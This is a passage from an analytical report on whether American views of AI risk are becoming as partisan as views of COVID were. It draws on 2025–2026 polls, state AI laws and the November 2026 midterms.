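Among the legislators, 76 per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans thought AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern. They disagreed about remedies, with 67 per cent of Democrats but only 38 per cent of Republicans favouring formal government regulation. Most Republicans preferred a looser approach.

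The laws followed a similar pattern. In 2019 Idaho considered a bill on software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Its Republican sponsor first wanted proof that the software was free of bias, and the hearing turned into an argument about race. He then changed the bill to require only that the public could inspect how the software worked, and the legislature passed it unanimously. Bail insurers, who stood to lose business to the software, had helped write the bill. In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law that made employers tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews, but some Republicans voted against a 2021 amendment that made employers report applicants' race.

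In Colorado, a 2021 bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote after insurers testified against it and civil rights and consumer groups testified for it. No academics appeared. A year later, six academics supported a bill to restrict the use of facial recognition by police and schools. Only two witnesses opposed it, and some Republicans voted for it.

Jacobson and colleagues conclude that AI stayed bipartisan while it was too new to be associated with either party. Sponsors could avoid areas where the parties were already fighting by choosing which existing policy area to attach AI to, a tactic the researchers call subsystem shopping. Academics and threatened industries helped win Republican support, and AI developers had not yet organised their lobbying. The study is limited because only about 2 per cent of the legislators invited took part, the case studies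 cover only bills that passed, and none of the laws dealt with catastrophe.

Some of these conditions no longer held by late 2026. Voters now had cues, because the president and the Democratic leader in the House had taken opposite sides. The developers had become well-organised lobbyists. By comparing AI with climate change, Trump had also tied it to one of the parties' oldest disputes, a link that a successful sponsor in Idaho or Colorado would have tried hard to avoid.

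The idea that AI might escape human control is still fairly new, and neither party has a traditional position on it. Kennedy and Lieu both wanted a kill switch. Members of both parties also continued to support mild remedies, such as the bills from Thune and Klobuchar and from Obernolte and Trahan. If the Illinois pattern holds, Republican support will shrink as proposals move from publishing safety plans to slowing development.

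The role of experts is harder to judge. In the survey, legislators of both parties ranked academics second among the groups they would listen to on AI's ethical and social implications. Republicans also valued the advice of private companies much more than Democrats did. Yet when Amodei and Altman asked for regulation, several senators took the request as proof that they wanted something. Hinton and Bengio, who do not run AI companies, might be more persuasive.

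### Republican unity on COVID and on AI

Republican leaders were never united on COVID either. Governor Mike DeWine closed Ohio's schools early, and Senator Tom Cotton was alarmed about the virus in January 2020. The Trump administration asked Americans to avoid groups of more than ten people on 16 March, four days before Gadarian and colleagues began their survey. The parties' supporters were already behaving differently by then. Divided messages from Republican leaders did not prevent a partisan gap over COVID, so they may not prevent one over AI.

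Thune, Tillis and Norman contradicted Trump within days on whether the danger from AI was real. In early 2020, few congressional Republicans told reporters that the president was wrong about COVID, and they mostly just emphasised different aspects of the pandemic from Democrats. COVID also forced people to act on their leaders' messages every day, by wearing a mask or going to church, and their neighbours could see what they did. Most voters don't have to do anything about AI risk, so they have fewer occasions to take a side and less reason to defend it.

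On balance, Republican leaders gave their supporters more divided messages about AI than about COVID. That judgement rests mainly on quotations that reporters chose. A better test would be to count what all members of Congress posted about AI, as Green and colleagues did for COVID. Trump also reaches far more Republicans than Thune does.

The disagreement continued through the autumn. On 2 October Raw Story, citing Politico, reported that Hawley's campaign against the AI companies had exposed a split between him and Trump. Later that month Bernie Moreno attacked Amodei as alarmist, and on 30 November Amodei was still asking for federal rules.

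Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms and will take control in January 2027. Thune will then lose the power to decide which bills the Senate votes on. Democrats will write most of the AI bills that reach the floor, so Republican voters may more readily see them as the other side's idea. Trump will have to sign or veto any bill that passes.

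## Whether voters divide on AI risk as they did on COVID

In September 2026, Republican leaders publicly contradicted one another about AI, while Democratic leaders mostly agreed that it was dangerous. Polls from those weeks show some difference between the two parties' supporters, but a gap of 10 or 20 points is hard to interpret on its own. COVID is a useful comparison because pollsters asked about it repeatedly as the parties moved apart.

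### The party gap over COVID

Pew asked about the disease from the start. The table gives percentages, and counts independents with the party they lean towards.

| Question and date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID is a major threat to the health of the population (mid-March 2020) | 59 | 33 | 26 |
| The same (mid-July 2020) | 85 | 46 | 39 |
| More worried that states will lift restrictions too quickly than too slowly (early April 2020) | 81 | 51 | 30 |
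| The same (early May 2020) | 87 | 47 | 40 |
| Has had at least one dose of a vaccine (late August 2021) | 86 | 60 | 26 |

The parties already disagreed about the threat from COVID before most Americans had lived under any restrictions, and the gap grew by half in four months. Worry rose in both parties during that time, by 13 points among Republicans and 26 among Democrats. A widening gap therefore does not by itself show that one side has begun to dismiss a danger.

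The parties moved in opposite directions on restrictions, though the Republican change was small. By May 2020, about half of Republicans worried more that the rules would last too long than that they would end too soon. The vaccination figures are the most informative in one respect, because they record what people did, or said they had done, and not just their opinions.

### What AI polls measure

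Headlines about AI polls tend to treat four questions as one: whether AI could really cause a catastrophe, how serious people think the risk is, whether they want the government to regulate AI, and whether they want the United States to slow down even if China gains from it.

A Republican engineer might think AI could destroy humanity but worry much more about inflation. He might want inspectors in AI companies' labs but, because of China, oppose slowing AI development. Pollsters would report him as alarmed or relaxed depending on what they asked, even though his views hadn't changed.

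### Belief that AI could destroy humanity

The parties are closest on whether the danger exists. In a September 2026 Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, 70 per cent of 2024 Kamala Harris voters and 60 per cent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI would destroy humanity (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). About 17 per cent of all respondents were almost certain that AI could wipe people out, and this group was evenly split between Harris and Trump voters.

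Some people choose a frightening answer to express unease, or because they aren't paying much attention, so the results are not all careful forecasts. In an earlier YouGov poll on possible causes of human extinction, 44 per cent of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and a quarter thought the same of an alien invasion. Such answers inflate the totals, but they would distort the gap between the parties only if one party's supporters gave them more often.

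The best evidence of a change over time comes from comparing liberals with conservatives. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In September 2026 the figures were 61 and 44 per cent.

Conservatives were therefore 3 points ahead of liberals in 2023 and 17 points behind in 2026, a swing of 20 points. Liberals moved by 19 points and conservatives by 1, so liberals account for 95 per cent of the swing. Chance could easily produce a one-point change but would almost never produce a 19-point change, even if each poll included only 300 liberals.

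Growing distrust among conservatives is a poor explanation of this pattern. If more of them had come to dismiss the people giving the warnings, we would expect fewer to be worried in 2026 than in 2023, but the number hardly changed. The 2023 result doesn't fit the explanation either. Most of the fall in Republicans' trust in scientists had happened by the end of 2021, yet in 2023 conservatives were at least as worried about AI as liberals.

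Distrust of experts could still explain the divide if the attack on Hugging Face and the warnings that followed would have alarmed everybody had distrust not held conservatives back. If conservatives had moved as far as liberals did, 64 per cent of them would now be concerned, so distrust would have to explain a shortfall of 20 points. It would also have to have had a large effect in 2026 and none in 2023. That could have happened if the newer warnings depended more on the authority of experts, or if politicians had given conservatives a reason to extend their COVID-era distrust to AI. The second possibility is hard to tell apart from conservatives simply adopting their leaders' views on AI.

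A simpler explanation would be that something alarmed liberals. By 2026 Trump supported the AI industry, and Democrats had come to dislike AI companies intensely. Many liberals may have found it easier to believe the worst about AI once they associated it with Trump, much as many conservatives had dismissed the worst warnings about COVID when they associated them with his opponents.

YouGov has asked people how concerned they are about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth. A commenter in *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought that asking about concern probably biased the answers. A person can be concerned about a possibility she considers remote, so the question measures a mixture of belief and worry. If the bias was constant, however, it would raise the figures in both years and leave the change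 between them about right.

Worry also did not rise steadily. MarketingProfs reported that 36 per cent of the 1,110 adults in a YouGov survey at the end of 2024 were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. That is lower than the figure for either liberals or conservatives in 2023, so much of the liberals' rise probably came in the 21 months after that survey. In March 2026 YouGov asked more broadly about any technology ending the human race, and 46 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans were concerned. A modest party gap over technological catastrophe therefore existed six months before Trump called AI risks a hoax.

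### How serious the risk seems

The parties look further apart when pollsters ask about strong concern. In the September poll, which YouGov ran with The Economist from the 18th to the 21st, 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The 24-point gap between the parties is close to the 26-point gap over COVID in March 2020, and "very serious", like "major threat", leaves out people with milder concerns. Of the poll results, this one counts most against the view that AI has escaped party politics. Independents were closer to Democrats, so Republicans stood out more than Democrats did.

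"The risks of AI" also include many risks other than extinction. A Democrat could have been thinking of lost jobs, deepfakes or the water that data centres use. In a Quinnipiac University poll released on 30 September, 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent were more concerned about AI agents doing so by themselves.

Republicans used to be more worried than Democrats about AI, at least in daily life. Pew asks people whether the growing use of AI makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. In 2023, 59 per cent of Republicans and 46 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that by June 2025 the figures were 50 and 51 per cent. Only 31 per cent of Democrats were more concerned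 than excited in 2021.

None of this movement was visible in the national figure, which was 52 per cent in the summer of 2023 and again in June 2026, and stayed within two points of that level in the annual surveys in between (Pew Research Center, 2026).

These figures are also hard to reconcile with the idea that COVID made Republicans dismissive of AI's dangers. In summer 2023 Republicans were 13 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI, and that October their confidence in scientists was at its lowest in Pew's series. Their concern then fell while their confidence in scientists recovered slightly. Trump's return to office with a government that promoted AI explains the fall more naturally. But the question was about AI in daily life, not catastrophe, so the early Republican lead may reflect the older conservative wariness that Castelo and Ward found, and may be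 a poor guide to how Republicans would receive a warning about extinction.

### Two studies from October 2025

Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes research and tools on reasoning, found no political divide in overall concern about AI in October 2025. For *Study Report*, by Travis M., 403 Americans recruited online rated 16 worries, from low-quality content to superintelligence, on a scale from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). The study averaged each person's ratings and checked whether politics, age, education, income, religion and other traits predicted the result. Being more conservative made no significant difference. Women and people who called themselves spiritual were slightly more concerned, but all the traits together explained only 8 per cent of the variation.

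Conservatives were less worried than progressives about two of the 16 items. The correlations were −0.22 for inequality caused by AI and −0.16 for bias and discrimination, so conservatism explained about 5 and 3 per cent of the variation in those answers. People seem to have applied their existing opinions about inequality and discrimination to AI. Politics had no notable effect on answers about superintelligence.

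The sample was small and did not represent the whole country. The study also put three overlapping measures of conservatism (general, economic and social) into the same calculation, where each can hide the effect of the others. It reported correlations for single worries only above 0.15, so it could have left out a weak link between politics and fear of superintelligence. Still, the study makes a divide as large as the one over COVID unlikely.

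A larger survey from the same month, in the autumn of 2025, had a similar result. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) polled 2,519 adults, nearly half of whom thought AI very or extremely risky for society, and described AI as "not a polarized issue". The parties differed in how far they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, a gap that might have carried over to AI, but the researchers did not find a matching divide there.

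### Beliefs about AI's winners and losers

Economic questions about AI divide people along more familiar lines. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein et al. asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians what they thought AI would do to prices, the quality of products and jobs, and whether it would help workers or replace them. They then used latent class analysis, a statistical method, to identify groups of people with similar patterns of answers.

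According to Dolan's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (2026), the method produced four groups. One group expected AI to help workers and make products cheaper and better. At the other extreme, a substantial share of the public expected it to harm consumers and replace workers' skills. People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that would delay job losses, while optimists preferred retraining and other help for workers adapting to AI. These beliefs already lined up with party preference, and Borwein et al. conclude that politicians could easily exploit the division.

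This is consistent with the findings from Clearer Thinking, because the two studies asked about different things. The parties have argued about wages and regulation for a century, so people can fit AI's effect on jobs into an existing dispute. The risk of an AI takeover is not yet part of that dispute. Politicians could change this by talking about job losses and takeover together, as Sanders does, and voters might then see fear of extinction as part of the left's case against large companies.

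The study cannot show how fast that might happen, since it records beliefs at one time, and it did not ask about COVID.

### Support for regulation

Republicans are less supportive of regulating AI than Democrats are, but few of them think the government has gone too far in doing so. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two identically worded surveys of about 1,300 adults, one in February and March 2026 and the other in June and July.

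| Answer | Democrats, Feb–Mar | Republicans, Feb–Mar | Democrats, Jun–Jul | Republicans, Jun–Jul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77 | 53 | 80 | 58 |
| About the right amount | 13 | 38 | 12 | 31 |
| Too much | 9 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| AI will have a negative impact on the country over 10 years | 45 | 38 | 41 | 36 |

By the summer of 2026 the parties were 22 points apart on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI, but only 5 points apart on whether AI would be bad for the country. The Republicans who did not want more regulation were mostly content with things as they were. Only 9 per cent of Republicans said there was too much regulation, about the same as among Democrats. In May 2020, by contrast, about half of Republicans said their greater worry was that COVID restrictions would last too long. Few ordinary Republicans, therefore, seem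 to have been persuaded that the government was overreaching on AI. The comparison is slightly favourable to AI regulation, though, because there was not yet much of it to complain about, and people might feel differently about a strict licensing law once it existed.

Before AI became a national issue, local politicians were also divided more over the remedy than the danger. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and a similar number in 2023. Democrats and Republicans expected much the same effects from AI, but Democrats were more supportive of regulation. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, and the share who wanted AI regulated rose from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats and from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans, which narrowed the gap from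 32 points to 16. Republican officials could evidently become more supportive of regulation within a year, while the pandemic was still a fresh memory.

By September 2026, 86 per cent of Americans in the Quinnipiac survey said they would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Even without figures by party, this total limits how divided the parties can be. If a third of the sample were Republicans, and everyone in the 14 per cent who did not support the requirement was a Republican, 58 per cent of Republicans would still support it. A Reuters/Ipsos poll cited in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) also found that most voters wanted new regulations and thought Congress and the Trump administration were not taking AI's risks seriously enough.

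People can support AI rules without believing AI safety warnings. Engagious, a company that tests political messages, found that people supported six AI policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes (Engagious, 2026). The company had also tested the argument that people should worry because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

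That is the closest result in these polls to what carryover would produce, because conservatives rejected a warning that relied on the reputations of the people giving it. But the three men run technology companies, which many conservatives had resented since well before 2020, and Engagious did not report whether the sceptical conservatives were the ones who had lost trust in health officials. The result does suggest that campaigners seeking conservative support should argue for the policy without citing the executives.

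### Slowing down when China may not

A slowdown would delay the benefits of AI, which a safety rule may not do, and Republicans are more reluctant to accept that delay. In the Politico poll, 58 per cent of Harris voters and 44 per cent of Trump voters agreed that AI was now so advanced that companies should pause development. Only 28 per cent of Harris voters wanted to keep building powerful AI for its benefits, compared with 40 per cent of Trump voters. Trump voters were thus about evenly split on a pause, which Trump had ridiculed.

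Among Trump voters, 60 per cent saw a moderate or greater chance that AI would destroy humanity, but only 44 per cent supported a pause. At least 16 per cent therefore saw the danger without supporting a pause. This is the opposite of solution aversion, in which people who dislike a remedy come to doubt the problem it is meant to solve.

Concern about China explains some of their reluctance. Politico found the public divided over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind, and Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports that Trump voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead. Someone can hold that view and still fully accept the experts' account of the risk if they think a Chinese superintelligence would be worse than an American one.

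An AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, taken between 24 and 28 September, also found both division and agreement between the parties. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Large majorities in both parties said it was very important for the government to keep AI under human control and to protect workers. Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats gave more weight to the environment. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in New Mexico, worried that AI would make people lazy and weaken their connections with one another, but told the reporters that "the speed doesn't really bother me".

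Poll results depend heavily on the options offered. When Quinnipiac let people choose among four speeds, 47 per cent wanted companies to slow down and 30 per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. The 48 per cent who favoured a pause in Politico's poll probably include many who would have preferred a slowdown. A CBS News poll from the same month also found that Americans wanted AI development to slow but not stop (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

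### The two gaps compared

Most of the AI gaps are smaller than the COVID ones, though a difference in percentage points is a rough measure. Another measure is the share of the variation in people's answers that party explains, assuming the two groups in each comparison are equal in size. In July 2020, 85 per cent of Democrats and 46 per cent of Republicans called COVID a major threat. The variation between the parties is the square of half the gap, or 0.195² = 0.038. The total variation is the share who called COVID a major threat multiplied by the share who didn't, or 0.655 × 0.345 = 0.226. Party therefore explains 0.038 / 0.226, or 17 per cent, of the variation.

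The table gives the same calculation for AI. The left-leaning group is Democrats, liberals or Harris voters, and the right-leaning group is Republicans, conservatives or Trump voters. The AP-NORC figures, on whether AI is developing too fast, are approximate.

| Question about AI (2026) | Left-leaning group | Right-leaning group | Gap | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate chance that it destroys humanity (Sept.) | 70 | 60 | 10 | 1% |
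| Concerned that it will end humanity (Sept.) | 61 | 44 | 17 | 3% |
| Risks are very serious (Sept.) | 53 | 29 | 24 | 6% |
| Government has done too little (June–July) | 80 | 58 | 22 | 6% |
| Companies should pause (Sept.) | 58 | 44 | 14 | 2% |
| Developing too fast (Sept.) | 75 | 50 | 25 | 7% |

For COVID, the equivalent figures are 7 per cent for the threat in March 2020, 10 per cent for restrictions in April and 18 per cent in May, and 9 per cent for vaccination. By this measure, the parties were about as divided in September 2026 over how serious AI's risks were, and over its speed, as they had been over the threat of COVID in the first weeks of the pandemic. They were much closer on whether AI could destroy humanity. No AI question divided them nearly as much as COVID did in the summer of 2020.

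AI risk is a cross-cutting issue in the sense that it divides people within each party far more than it divides the parties. By that definition, so was COVID, even at its most partisan, because more than four fifths of the variation in answers about it was within the parties. The label therefore doesn't distinguish AI risk from COVID, and AI risk could still become more partisan, as the gap between the parties over the threat of COVID grew by half in only four months.

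### Polls taken around Trump's posts

Polls reveal little about whether Republicans changed their minds after 14 September, when Trump called AI risks a hoax. Pollsters ran many surveys that month but mostly asked new questions, so any difference from earlier polls would mostly reflect the change in wording.

The Quinnipiac survey repeated a question from March on whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 53 per cent said more harm, little changed from March. This suggests that neither the summer's warnings nor Trump's reply shifted opinion in the country as a whole on that question. But the parties may have moved in opposite directions and cancelled each other out, as they did in Pew's surveys between 2023 and 2025.

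*Trump and AI* (2026) polled 1,007 likely voters online one and two days after the posts, and asked whether they put safety or innovation first. Eighty per cent of Democrats and 77 per cent of independents chose safety. So did 73 per cent of Republicans, even though Trump had just told his supporters that there was a conspiracy against AI.

The same Republicans had no clear opinion of his AI policy. While 77 per cent approved of his job performance, only 40 per cent approved of how he handled AI, and 42 per cent were not sure. They also disagreed about his priorities, with 42 per cent saying he put innovation first and 28 per cent saying safety. Perhaps many had not heard the cue yet, or had heard the part in which he boasted of having the companies under control.

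In early 2020 Trump's supporters also had little time to absorb his views, but Gadarian and colleagues found that they behaved differently from Democrats within weeks. The AI poll was taken too early to rule out a similar split. Safety was also an easy answer to choose, since the question didn't say what the country would have to give up for it.

### The November midterms

Before the election neither party had a clear advantage on AI. In April 2026, Fox News (2026) found that 51 per cent of registered voters preferred the Democrats on the issue and 46 per cent the Republicans. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a mid-September New York Times/Siena poll that put the Republicans ahead by 42 to 40 per cent. Both leads were within the margin of error. The polls also handled undecided voters differently, since only 3 per cent named neither party in the first,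 compared with 18 per cent in the second. The two results therefore do not show that voters switched sides.

AI was the only subject in the Times/Siena poll on which Republicans led. Two weeks later, only about half of each party's supporters told AP-NORC that their own party would handle AI better, and about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on the issue.

Few voters seem to have treated AI as a reason to choose a candidate, even when they expected it to cause human extinction. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June, 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but just 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that a quarter of all voters expected extinction but did not rank AI as important, which leaves about 2 per cent who expected extinction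 and ranked AI as important. In August 2020, by contrast, Pew found that 82 per cent of Joe Biden's supporters and 39 per cent of Trump's called the coronavirus very important to their vote. The questions differ, but the difference in results is too large for wording to explain. The summer's events may have raised AI's importance by November.

In the midterms, voters gave Democrats control of Congress and also voted against the data centre industry. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, counts 41 ballot measures on data centres, 40 of which went against the industry. In Texas, which Republicans had held for 32 years, Democrat Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after campaigning for an immediate halt to data centre construction. In New Hampshire, Republican Governor Kelly Ayotte took up the demand for a moratorium and won re-election.

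David Krueger is an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who founded a non-profit that warns the public about AI. He argues that voters were objecting to more than electricity bills and want a pause on AI development itself. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence in a poll published shortly before the election. Krueger also says that most Americans, including 70 per cent of Democrats, would support American companies pausing on their own until Congress acts. He does not give the figure for Republicans, which would be more informative.

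The polls only partly support his reading. Trump voters preferred a pause to carrying on by just 4 points, and when Quinnipiac offered a slowdown as well, more people chose the slowdown. Voting against a data centre is also an odd way to seek a pause, because the company can build it in another county. People who live next to one have reasons to object that are unrelated to AI.

Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, concluded instead in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Even so, it reported that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did badly and groups that favoured safety rules did well, and it thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely. This more cautious reading fits better with how few voters had named AI as a priority. Hinojosa won in a year when Democrats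 were winning widely, so her position on data centres may have helped her or may have made no difference.

The election does show that opposition to the industry's building plans crossed party lines. In the Annenberg survey that summer, 54 per cent of Republicans opposed new data centres in their area and 19 per cent supported them. Among Democrats, 69 per cent were opposed and 10 per cent in favour. Republican opposition had risen by 15 points since the spring, so Ayotte could take up the cause without alienating her party.

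Researchers could learn more from the ballot measures than from the contests between candidates, because voters could oppose a data centre without choosing a party. Counties that gave Trump the same share of the vote in 2016 had quite different vaccination rates in 2021. If the less vaccinated of these counties were also unusually hostile or unusually friendly to data centres, that would suggest that pandemic attitudes affect the politics of AI beyond the effect of party. It would still be evidence about attitudes to data centres, not about whether voters believed an AI could escape from one.
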